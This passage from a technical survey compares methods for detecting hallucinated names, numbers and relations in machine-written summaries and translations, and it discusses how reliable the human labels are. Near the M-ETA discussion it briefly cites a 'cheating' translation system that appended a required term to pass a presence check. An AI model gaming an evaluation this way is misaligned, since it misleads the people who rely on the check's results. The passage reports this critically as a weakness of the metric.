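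Detailed rules can settle such cases, but other people may not accept them. Ding and colleagues allow a summary to state the content of a quotation as fact, as long as the article names the speaker. This makes labelling more consistent, but a summary that turns a politician's claim into fact would mislead many readers. They also relabelled material from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark. In one article, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary says "Syrian airspace". The earlier annotators all marked this as an error. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country, though most readers would probably agree with the earlier annotators.

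### What annotators miss

Annotators can agree with each other and still overlook errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had language models write 96 summaries of amateur short stories from Reddit, then checked them in three ways. First, three freelancers judged every sentence, agreeing with a kappa of 0.85. Next, three of the researchers judged whole summaries. They agreed unanimously on only 46% at first and discussed the rest until they agreed. Finally, three new freelancers judged the summaries after reading a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

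The researchers then merged the results, accepting every error from the first two methods but reviewing those from the third. They ended up with 60 unfaithful summaries.

| Method | Summaries flagged | Accepted as unfaithful | Share of the 60 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 58% |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 43 | 72% |
| Freelancers shown possible errors | 65 | 50 | 83% |

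Merging the labels reduced the share of faithful summaries from 63.5% to 37.5%. Even this figure may be too high, since it doesn't count errors that all three groups missed. Some of the missed errors are obvious once someone points them out. One summary described a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, when in fact he is luring a woman to her death so that he can eat her heart.

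Showing people possible errors helped them find more, but it also misled them. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father, and the curse also ruins the narrator's life. GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling the narrator a victim of the curse, and the freelancers agreed, even though the narrator says outright that the woman cursed her. Of the 65 summaries this group flagged, 15 were faithful.

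The results also depended on who judged the summaries. In a trial run, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, called 97% of the summaries faithful. Freelancers from Upwork called 64% faithful, and the researchers called 45% faithful. FRANK also used Mechanical Turk, but its workers had to pass a qualification test and ongoing checks. Their majority verdicts agreed with an expert's, with a kappa of 0.86.

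Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked disputed labels in two older collections of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary, gave a reason and quoted the words at fault. Where at least one model disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the case using all of this information, up to 100 cases per collection. They agreed with each other on 88% of cases in one collection and 83% in the other, and settled most of the rest by discussion or a vote.

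When both models had found a hallucination in a summary originally labelled consistent, the adjudicators agreed in 43 of 44 cases. When both models had found no hallucination in a summary originally labelled hallucinated, the adjudicators agreed in only 27 of 40. The adjudicators may have been correcting real oversights, or they may have been persuaded by a specific claim with a quotation attached. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody judged the same cases without seeing the models' reasons, or with made-up claims of hallucination mixed in. The false alarms in Subbiah and colleagues' study suggest that persuasion plays some part.

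Annotators may also forgive an error in a summary that is mostly right. Many benchmarks have only one human label for each summary, and by definition one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tests whether people apply this rule. Five language models judged each sentence separately, and the researchers combined the verdicts by taking the minimum or the mean. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If people follow the rule, their labels should track the minimum more closely than the mean.

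On AggreFact-Other, a mixed collection, human labels tracked the mean more closely for all five models. On two other collections, this was true for three of the five. The fourth, HaluEval, showed the clearest effect, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator, so it's weak evidence about people. A manual review is more convincing, because the correlations were all low and the models made many mistakes. One annotator reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. Outside HaluEval, 37 of the 51 sentences were unfaithful.

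### Human labels as a standard for programs

These problems limit how well any automatic checker can score. A perfect checker graded against the original labels for the 1,749 pairs that Seo and colleagues collected would be marked wrong on all 117 mislabelled pairs. If the labels on the 159 ambiguous pairs are as good as random, it would also be marked wrong on about half of those, giving it an accuracy of about 89%. A checker that scored 95% would probably have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

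Bad labels can also change how checkers rank. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous pairs, MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth among nine models. In the meeting summaries, removing ambiguous sentences also brought automatic verdicts closer to human ones. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) reviews more than 40 studies and lists poor alignment with human judgement among the main weaknesses of current evaluation methods. Some of that misalignment must come from the human judgements themselves.

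Annotators miss some errors and mark some supported text as unsupported, so there is no simple correction. The story summaries contained far more errors than the first annotators had found. In a set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, Seo and colleagues changed at least 15 of 47 "unsupported" labels to "supported".

This kind of annotation is useful for showing which types of error a system makes, and it gives a rough minimum for how often those errors occur. It can't give the error rate in everyday use, because researchers choose the texts and often prefer difficult ones. It also doesn't measure omissions, because the annotators marked only words that were in the summary.

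## Matching names, numbers and relations against the source

Wrong entities were the most common errors in the FRANK study, and a program can find some of them with little more than a text search. It lists the names in a summary and looks for each one in the source. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turn the result into a score called precision-source:

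$$\text{prec}_s = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)}$$

Here $N(h)$ is the number of named entities in the summary, such as people, places, organisations and events, and $N(h \cap s)$ is the number of those with a match in the source.

Suppose an article reports that Anna Novak, who runs Danube Bank, announced in Vienna that the bank would buy Alpine Credit. A summariser writes, "Anna Novak said in Vienna that Danube Bank would buy Baltic Trust." Three of the four names in the summary appear in the article, so the score is 0.75. An editor can also use the unmatched name, Baltic Trust, to see which part of the summary to check.

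If the summary had said that Alpine Credit would buy Danube Bank, all four names would match and the score would be 1. The false phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from a summary of the Goldsmith article, also scores 1. The article contains both "London" and "Sadiq Khan", and the words that make the phrase false, "former" and "mayor", aren't names.

The matching rule is loose. A name passes if the source contains any one of its words, other than very common ones such as "the", so "Barack Obama" passes if the source contains only "Obama". But "Nigel Goldsmith" and "Zac Goldwin", two invented names from the same set of summaries, also pass, because the article contains "Goldsmith" and "Zac". In the bank example, "Baltic Bank" would pass because of the word "Bank".

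The rule can also be too strict, rejecting terms that a person would accept. If the source spells out "World Health Organization", the abbreviation "WHO" has no match. "Italians" fails if the source says "people in Italy".

Human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles score about 97%, but the BBC journalists' sentences score only 79% because they often name people and places that the rest of the article doesn't. Nan and colleagues removed the BBC examples with unmatched names, about a third of the training set, and trained the summariser BART on the others. BART's score rose from 94% to 98%.

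A higher score doesn't always mean a more informative summary. Before the filtering, BART wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink fewer cups of coffee than those in the UK, a comparison that isn't in the article. Afterwards it wrote that "the desire to drink coffee may be encoded in our DNA", which precision-source can't score because it contains no names.

The check is easy to run, since it needs only a standard name-recognition program and a text search. It is less clear how well it agrees with human judgements of faithfulness. Nan and colleagues looked through ten human-written summaries and found no mistakes in the recognition or matching of names, but they didn't compare the scores with human ratings.

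### Checking the relations between names

In one real case, a summariser gave the actor Peter Duryea's year of birth as 1907. That was his father's; the son's was 1939. Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, use this example to argue for comparing whole facts. Their program converts a text into triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963). It then calculates

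$$\text{fact}_{acc} = \frac{|F_T' \cap F_G'|}{|F_G'|}$$

where $F_G'$ and $F_T'$ contain the triples from the generated summary and from a trusted text, limited to those whose subject and relation occur in both. If the trusted text says that Pitt was born in 1963 and the summary says 1961, the score is 0. ROUGE-1, a standard measure based on shared words, gives the same summary 0.83 because five of its six words are right.

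The trusted text in this study was a human-written summary, although Lamsiyah and colleagues present the method as a comparison with the source. The formula also drops any claim that has no counterpart in the trusted text. If the summary adds that Pitt won a chess tournament, the score doesn't change, so the measure can't detect most extrinsic hallucinations.

A source check could instead count unmatched triples as errors, but then every fact that the program failed to extract from the source would cause a false alarm. The best version of the program recovered only 61% of the facts in the test data. Its precision was 72%, which is probably an underestimate because the test data came from an incomplete database. When two people reviewed a sample of the triples marked wrong for a closely related version, they accepted 78% of them.

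Four raters scored the factual accuracy of 30 summaries about actors and 30 on mixed subjects. For the actor summaries, the best triple measure had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings, compared with 0.64 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. For the mixed subjects, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.44. With so few summaries, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Actors were the easier subject because the program only recognises a fixed list of relations, which includes facts such as birth dates and professions. Open-ended extraction covers more relations, but its triples are harder to compare because sentences with the same meaning, such as "She was born in that town" and "that town is her birthplace", produce different triples. Scores based on open-ended triples had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.13 with the ratings. Even with the fixed list, errors can occur when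 a text uses "wife" in place of "spouse", or when a "not" reverses a fact.

Later measures are designed to be less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) describes a measure that labels who did what to whom, so that active and passive versions of a sentence match. The measure performed about as well as existing ones but was impractically slow on long texts. The paper also found no significant differences among the leading measures, because the test sets were too small to show any.

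*FactSim* (2026) uses GPT-4 to extract the facts, then compares them as vectors, which represent meaning as numbers. This is a reasonable way to match synonyms, but two different birth years may have very similar vectors.

Extraction can fail even when the source is a table. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) tested an older measure that extracts facts from automatically written sports reports and looks them up in the match data. The measure found only 35–40% of the errors that people had marked. It works only if the report presents facts in the same form as the table. For example, it missed invented claims about the points scored in each half.

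### Checking each grammatical link

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, avoid extracting facts from the source. They use a standard parser to divide the output sentence into dependency arcs, which are grammatical links between two words, such as a verb and its subject. A trained model then estimates the probability that the source supports each arc, and the sentence's score is the average:

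$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of arcs in the output sentence and $p_i$ is the model's probability for arc $i$. In "Alpine Credit would buy Danube Bank", the arcs from "buy" to its subject and object are both wrong. In "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", the source does not support the arc between "mayor" and "Khan". In principle, the method can therefore catch both errors that precision-source misses, and the low-scoring arcs show where they are.

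Strictly, a single unsupported arc makes a sentence unfaithful, but Goyal and Durrett found that using the lowest arc score as the sentence's score gave very unstable results. Averaging the arc scores instead can hide an error in a long sentence. If eight arcs score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.85.

Labelling arcs by hand is slow, so the researchers trained the model on automatic labels. They assumed that the source supports every arc in a good paraphrase, and that new arcs in a paraphrasing program's worst attempts are errors. Their own labels for 100 sentence pairs matched the automatic ones 82% of the time.

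The main test used 373 news sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The model scored the correct one higher in 83.6% of cases, almost the same as the 83.9% reported for people. Counting the arcs that the two texts share was right in 74.8% of cases. However, choosing the better of two sentences is easier than deciding whether one sentence is acceptable, and the model didn't have to find the relevant passage in a long article.

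The extra complexity may bring little benefit. A general entailment model that used the same underlying network and judged whole sentences chose correctly 82.0% of the time. The two methods tied at 79% when choosing between paraphrases.

Synonyms often cause false alarms. For example, the model gave a low score to a sentence that replaced "variations" with "changes". It may also reject correct inferences, because its training data consisted of paraphrases, which entail each other. A text about the Australian prime minister John Howard entails that he is a political representative of Australia, but the second description is too general to be a paraphrase. The model also handles negation poorly, because the arcs don't mark it.

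### Numbers

Precision-source skips dates and numbers because there are too many ways to write them. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, built a separate checker called HERMAN for dates, times, percentages, sums of money and other quantities. They trained it on the BBC collection, using the journalists' summaries as correct examples and making incorrect ones by replacing each quantity in a summary with a random one of the same type from the article.

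HERMAN distinguished the original summaries from the altered ones with an accuracy of about 80%, but this isn't good evidence that it can check whether the article supports a summary. About 55% of the journalists' summaries contain a quantity, while fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain quantities that also appear in the article. The quantities substituted into the altered summaries always appear in the article. By a rough calculation, a program could therefore be right about 85% of the time just by treating a number's presence in the article as a sign of error, which is the opposite of what a source check should do.

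Zhao and colleagues also used HERMAN to choose among a summariser's candidate sentences. Three volunteers compared its choice with the summariser's own in 37 cases where the two differed in essentially one quantity. The volunteers were unanimous in 19 cases and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to HERMAN about 18% of the time. The other 18 cases split evenly between HERMAN and the summariser.

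Some individual cases are more informative than the totals. In one, HERMAN selected a sentence that gave a three-year-old crash victim's age as six. In another, the article said a British insurance tax would rise from 6% to 9.5%. HERMAN selected a summary saying premiums would rise "by 9.5%" over one saying they would rise by 9%, and all three volunteers agreed with the choice. The article says *to* 9.5%, not *by* 9.5%, but searching for the number doesn't reveal the mistake because 9.5% appears in the source.

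### The Composite Hallucination Index

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, combine checks on names, relations and quantities into a single Composite Hallucination Index. Each check compares three sets of items, taken from the source, a human-written reference summary and the machine's summary. The index for entities is

$$\text{EHI} = \frac{e^{EF} + e^{PH}}{e^{EF} + e^{PH} + e^{OF} + e^{NH} + e^{LF}}$$

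All five quantities lie between 0 and 1. $EF$ measures how far all three texts share the same names, and $PH$ measures the overlap between the reference and the machine's summary. These two raise the score, and the other three lower it. $OF$ measures the overlap between the source and the machine's summary, $NH$ is the share of names in the machine's summary that occur in neither of the other texts, and $LF$ is meant to measure names the machine left out.

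The quantity index (QHI) has the same form, and the relation index (RHI*) has one more term in the denominator. The composite is their harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to low values:

$$\text{CHI} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{EHI}} + \frac{1}{\text{RHI*}} + \frac{1}{\text{QHI}}}$$

Because $OF$ lowers the score, a summary loses points for using names from the source. Even if all three texts contain exactly the same names, the entity index is only 0.50. No index can exceed $2e/(2e+3)$, or about 0.64, so the published formulas can't have produced some of the scores in the paper's worked cases, which range from 0.82 to 0.95.

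Two quantities match if they are identical, within 5% of each other, linked by a calculation that the source supports, or equivalent dates. The 5% tolerance allows a summary to round 2,487,000 to 2.5 million, but it also allows $2.9 billion where the source has $2.8 billion. If the program compares years as plain numbers, 2015 also matches 2016.

Katwe and colleagues ran the index on 800 news, medical, legal and financial articles, each with five summaries. Correlations between the three indices ranged from −0.15 to 0.20, which showed that they measure largely different things. Quantities accounted for 39% of the errors in financial texts, compared with 18–20% in the other three fields.

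The comparison with human ratings used a different collection, SummEval, which contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. In the table, the first two columns of figures compare the systems' average scores, and the last compares individual summaries.

| Measure | All four ratings, by system | Consistency, by system | Consistency, by summary |
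|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Relation index alone | 0.56 | 0.51 | Not reported |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.39 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| MiniCheck | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The paper's main result is the figure of 0.66, but only the consistency rating concerns hallucination. A correlation of 0.25 across 16 systems could easily be due to chance. The composite agreed best with relevance ratings (0.70), which makes sense because it rewards similarity to a reference summary. Its correlation of 0.08 makes it nearly useless for deciding whether a particular summary contains a hallucination. About 82% of the summaries had the top consistency rating, which lowers every figure in the last column, but MiniCheck still reached 0.38 on the same summaries.

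The index takes about 4.3 seconds per document on an ordinary processor, compared with 7.6 for MiniCheck and 0.01 for ROUGE-L. The index also requires a reference summary for each new document, which would usually cost far more than the computing.

Medical synonyms cause false alarms. In one example, a good summary that used everyday terms such as "heart attack" scored 0.27 on the entity index, while a bad one with invented conditions scored 0.30. Replacing each term with a code from a medical database put the good summary ahead, at 0.47 to 0.35, but the bad summary still scored very slightly higher on the composite. Across 50 medical articles, the codes raised the entity index by an average of only 0.007.

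### Names and numbers in translations

A plain text search is much less useful for checking a translation, because a correct name may look different in the new language. The Russian name "Горбачёв" is "Gorbachev" in English and "Gorbatschow" in German. Titles can change completely. The Italian edition of *The Catcher in the Rye* is called *Il giovane Holden* ("young Holden"), so a literal translation of the title would be a mistake. Grammar also changes names. "In Warsaw" is "w Warszawie" in Polish, so a search for "Warszawa" won't find it.

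Numbers are harder to match than they look, because conventions differ even between languages that use the same digits. "1.500" means fifteen hundred in German and one and a half in English. A German "Billion" is an English trillion. French writes 70 as "soixante-dix", literally "sixty-ten", which a program could misread as two numbers.

A number checker therefore has to convert both texts to common values before comparing them. If the translator has also changed ten miles to 16 kilometres, the checker must convert the units and allow for rounding, and any tolerance will let some small errors through. It can also make the mistake HERMAN made with the insurance tax, since a translation can attach the right number to the wrong thing.

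Names can be matched across languages by looking up both versions in a multilingual database. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) describes KoBE, a measure from 2020 that links names in the source and the translation to database entries. It then counts how many of the source's entries also appear in the translation. "Munich" and "München" have the same entry, so they match. A translation could raise its score by adding extra names, so KoBE penalizes having too many. Names missing from the database are still a problem.

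Another solution is to have people list the acceptable translations of each name in advance. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024) introduces Manual Entity Translation Accuracy, or M-ETA, which is the percentage of names for which the translation contains any version on the list. In a training example shown in *Enhancing Entity Aware Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning* (2025), a question about a folk song has two accepted Italian translations, one that calls the song "Girotondo" and one that calls it "girotondo".

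SemEval-2025 Task 2 was a competition in translating English sentences with difficult names into ten languages. Its final ranking used the harmonic mean of M-ETA and COMET, a trained model that scores overall translation quality. Conia (2025) reports that the benchmark has more than 50,000 manually translated sentences.

The English-to-Spanish system in *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas, 2025) had a COMET score of 87.1 but an M-ETA score of only 24.6. General quality scores can evidently stay high when most of the difficult names are wrong. The system's combined score of 38.4 was the lowest of the 34 entries.

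Supplying the names helps a great deal. In *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation*, Xu (2025) gave language models the names listed in Wikidata, a public database, which raised M-ETA by up to 63 percentage points over the baselines and placed the system third overall. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) attributes the weak score of its GPT-4o baseline mainly to wrong names, and reports a higher score after adding Wikidata entries. The competition data specified which entry each sentence referred to, whereas a translator working on a new text would first have to identify the right one.

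M-ETA takes little compute once the lists exist, but someone has to write them for every name and language, so it is better suited to comparing systems than to checking a new translation. It raises a false alarm when a translator uses a good version that isn't on the list. It also misses any error in which the right name appears in the wrong place. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* cites a 2021 demonstration in which a "cheating" system added the required term to the end of its output and passed a check for the term's presence.

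## Testing summaries by entailment and by questions

A summary can contain all the right names and numbers and still be false, so most later checkers compare meaning. Some estimate whether the source entails each summary sentence. Others generate questions from the summary and test whether the answers found in the source match those in the summary.

### Scoring every pair of sentences

Entailment classifiers existed long before anyone used them on summaries. They learn from large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. An early attempt to use one on summaries simply entered the whole article as the first text and the whole summary as the second. *SummaC* reports that this attempt classified 52% of summaries correctly, little better than chance.

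One failure involved a document of only four sentences. The last of the three sentences in its summary was unsupported, but the classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. When the classifier compared that last sentence with each source sentence separately, its highest score was 0.04. Training on pairs of single sentences gives a classifier few examples of longer texts. The two well-supported summary sentences probably also raised the score, since the classifier scored all three together.

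SummaC therefore scores every source sentence against every summary sentence. The table illustrates this with an invented article about a bank and made-up entailment probabilities.

| Source sentence | "Danube Bank is buying Alpine Credit." | "Regulators have approved the purchase." |
|---|---|---|
| Danube Bank will buy Alpine Credit. | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Anna Novak, who runs Danube Bank, announced the purchase in Vienna. | 0.35 | 0.03 |
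| Regulators will rule on the purchase in June. | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **Highest score** | **0.97** | **0.06** |

The program keeps the highest score in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and then averages these scores. The result here is (0.97 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.515. For $M$ source sentences and $N$ summary sentences, with $E_{ij}$ as the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, the formula is

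$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le i \le M} E_{ij}.$$

An editor can also use the column scores to find which sentence to check. The average is less informative, since one bad sentence in a long summary may barely lower it.

Keeping only the highest score becomes riskier as the source gets longer. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score to 1% of unrelated pairs, and these mistakes are independent, an unsupported sentence has about a 40% chance of getting at least one high score from a 50-sentence article. A second version of SummaC reduces this risk by using all the scores for each summary sentence. It counts how many fall into each of 50 ranges, and a small trained layer converts the counts into one score. This raised balanced accuracy on the SummaC benchmark from 72.1% to 74.4%.

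With a classifier trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, splitting the texts into sentence pairs raised the simple version's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a classifier also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions to Wikipedia articles, the score was 72.1% either way. VitaminC contains nearly identical passages that support different claims, which may train a classifier to detect small discrepancies even in a long text.

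### Larger passages and different training data

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, compares each summary sentence with source passages of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), so two facts a few sentences apart can together support a summary sentence. It takes each summary sentence's highest score and averages these scores, as SummaC does. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) report that AlignScore's training set has 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including paraphrasing, question answering and fact-checking.

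Some of those examples were true claims labelled as false. To create false claims, AlignScore's developers took a passage that answered a question, hid the answer, and had a language model guess it. Many of the guesses were right or nearly right.

Wang and colleagues cleaned the data and trained a new model on about a tenth as many examples. The average area under the ROC curve across four benchmarks rose from 79.6 to 83.1 (out of 100). Much of this gain probably came from starting with a better model. In a separate comparison that kept AlignScore's original starting model, cleaner data raised the overall figure only from 83.2 to 84.1.

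They also found that small changes in spelling or number formatting could mislead AlignScore. It gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze", an error that a simple text search would have caught. Changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a sentence about the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.02.

*MiniCheck* (2024) targets sentences that contain several facts. One summary of a broadcast interview said airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one. A checker has to combine his remarks with the earlier part of the conversation to notice that he didn't disagree about weather.

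Its developers used GPT-4 to create training examples that require this kind of reasoning. They started with a claim, broke it into facts and, for each fact, had GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only when combined. For the fact that Anna Novak's bank is buying Alpine Credit, the sentences might be "Novak runs Danube Bank" and "Danube Bank is buying Alpine Credit". GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that left one out. The two documents look very similar, but only the first supports the claim.

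A second set of examples starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage, and the developers delete one source sentence at a time to see which facts the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment collection. The best model has 770 million parameters, very small by current standards. It judges a claim against the whole passage, and the passages in its artificial training data averaged fewer than 200 words.

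Breaking summary sentences into separate facts before checking them lowered MiniCheck's average balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%. It raised GPT-4's from 75.3% to 75.6%, at about twice the cost. Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "they" with a name, didn't help either.

### Turning the summary into questions

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, and Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed checking summaries by asking questions about them. Wang, Cho and Lewis called their measure QAGS. The method has four steps:

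1. Pick out phrases in the summary, usually names and other noun phrases, to serve as expected answers.
2. Generate a question for each phrase.
3. Have a question-answering model answer each question from the source.
4. Compare the source's answers with those from the summary, and average the results.

One QAGS example is a news article about an attack in London. The summary gets the attacker's first name and the location wrong, and it lists a fire extinguisher among his weapons, although a bystander used it against him. The last column gives the F1 score for shared words, calculated here without counting "a".

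| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a knife and a fire extinguisher | a large knife | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday afternoon | Friday | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Faisal Khan | Usman Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Cambridge University building | Fishmongers' Hall | 0 |

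These four questions average 0.375, which is suitably low. But the wrong name still earns half a point because the surname matches.

Scores based on shared words can also be too low. For a summary of an article about mummified birds, QAGS generated a question about where the birds were found. The answer drawn from the summary was "ancient Egypt", and the answer drawn from the article was "six separate catacombs". Both are correct, but they share no words, so the score is 0.

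On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS agreed with human judgements much better than word-overlap measures did, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On BBC summaries its correlation was only 0.17. The BBC articles often lacked details such as first names, so the researchers added the journalist's own summary to each article before running QAGS or asking people to judge. This addition made the test easier in one respect than an ordinary source check.

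*QuestEval* (2021) measures relevance as well as consistency. It also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, so it can detect omissions, which one-way entailment can't. But a low combined score may mean that the summary left something out, even if everything in it is true. QuestEval's answering model can return "unanswerable" when a question is about something the text doesn't mention.

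### How errors spread from one step to the next

Each step depends on the one before. If the program picks only names in the first step, it generates no questions about most of the summary. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured such effects by replacing one component at a time in their question-based checker. The full system had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on held-out examples from the SummaC benchmark. The table shows the lowest-scoring alternative they tried at each step.

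| Step | Alternative | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick answers | Names only | 66.4% |
| Generate questions | A smaller model that rewords more freely | 67.0% |
| Answer from the source | A model trained on eight kinds of question data | 75.7% |
| Compare answers | Exact match only | 68.4% |

The choice of answering model seems to matter little, but this test used the same separate model throughout to decide whether each question was answerable. Accuracy fell to 72.1% when Fabbri and colleagues accepted the model's best guess for unanswerable questions instead of scoring them 0.

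QAGS's developers reviewed 400 questions about BBC summaries and found that its question-answering model answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article, compared with 1.75% from the summary. Another 8.75% of the questions were nonsensical. A faithful summary with the same rate of wrong answers from the article would score only about 0.67 if those answers shared no words with the right ones.

A hallucination can also get into the question itself. In the invented bank article, regulators haven't yet ruled on the purchase, but the summary says they have approved it. The program picks "regulators" as the expected answer and generates the question "Who has approved the purchase?" The article contains only one plausible answer, so a model that has to give one will answer "regulators". The answers match, and the false sentence gets a perfect score. The question "What have regulators approved?"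 also misses the error, because the answer is "the purchase" in both texts. The error is in the verb, which appears in the questions but never as an expected answer.

A better model would call both questions unanswerable because they assume something false. The summary would then get a low score, as it should, but the program would mark "regulators" and "the purchase" as the errors, and both are correct. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested how well QuestEval and QAFactEval find the phrase that is wrong in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. Both did worse than a program that flagged words missing from the article. About a quarter of the wrong words were outside noun phrases and names, so the checkers generated no questions about them, although the comparison didn't count this against them.

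Shorter questions contain fewer errors, but they can be ambiguous. For example, one summary correctly said that heavy rain had fallen in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary but several in the article, so a model reading the article could reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire". To test whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries. The human questions were no better at locating errors than the automatic ones. Choosing the best question for each phrase helped, but it required knowing in advance which phrases were wrong.

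The best results for whole summaries tend to come from long questions that repeat most of a sentence. Answering such a question is close to testing whether the source entails the sentence, so Kamoi and colleagues recommend testing entailment directly. Testing entailment is also faster. On the same hardware, SummaC processed more than 430 articles a minute and QuestEval about 23.

### Comparisons on shared human labels

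Developers have tended to report that their own kind of checker works best, often on different datasets. *TRUE* (2022) tested 12 measures on 11 human-labelled collections. Five contained summaries, and the others contained chatbot replies, claims for fact-checking and paraphrases. The main result is the average area under the ROC curve across nine collections, excluding two that overlapped with SummaC's training data.

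Across all nine collections, the two best entailment methods scored 81.5 and 81.4, and the best question-based method scored 80.7. The next best measure scored 72.2. On the five summary collections, the same three methods averaged about 83, 80 and 78, so entailment has a clearer lead there. Averaging the three methods' scores for each example raised the nine-collection result to 86.0, which suggests that the methods make different mistakes.

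The best entailment method in the test was a classifier with 11 billion parameters that read the whole source at once. Together with the VitaminC result, this suggests that splitting a document into sentences helps mostly by making up for a weak classifier. A smaller version of the same model scored 76.8.

Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. The researchers reviewed 80 examples that all three leading methods had got wrong and found that the label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 had wrong labels.

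Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, built the benchmark AggreFact from nine earlier collections of news summaries. They grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them and chose a separate threshold for each checker, dataset and age group. The table gives balanced accuracy for the oldest group, from before transformers were widely used, and for the newest, which includes BART and similar systems from around 2020.

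| Checker | CNN and Daily Mail, oldest | CNN and Daily Mail, newest | BBC, oldest | BBC, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| SummaC, simple version | 76.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, every checker did worse on summaries from the newest systems, and QAFactEval's score fell by nearly 19 points. Results on BBC articles were mixed. The size of each drop is uncertain because good systems make few errors for a checker to find. QAFactEval scored 67.8%, plus or minus about four points, when Tang and colleagues used a single threshold for all the CNN and Daily Mail summaries from the newest systems and a somewhat different set of examples.

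*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten collections in which people labelled individual sentences or claims. Four contain summaries of news, interviews or meetings. The other six mostly compare answers and claims with documents found by search. Every checker uses the middle of its score range as the threshold, which is more realistic than tuning a threshold for each collection. The first column of figures averages the published results for the four summary collections.

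| Checker | Four summary collections | All ten | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 60.9% | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC, simple version | 63.3% | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 66.4% | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 73.8% | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 75.3% | $107 |

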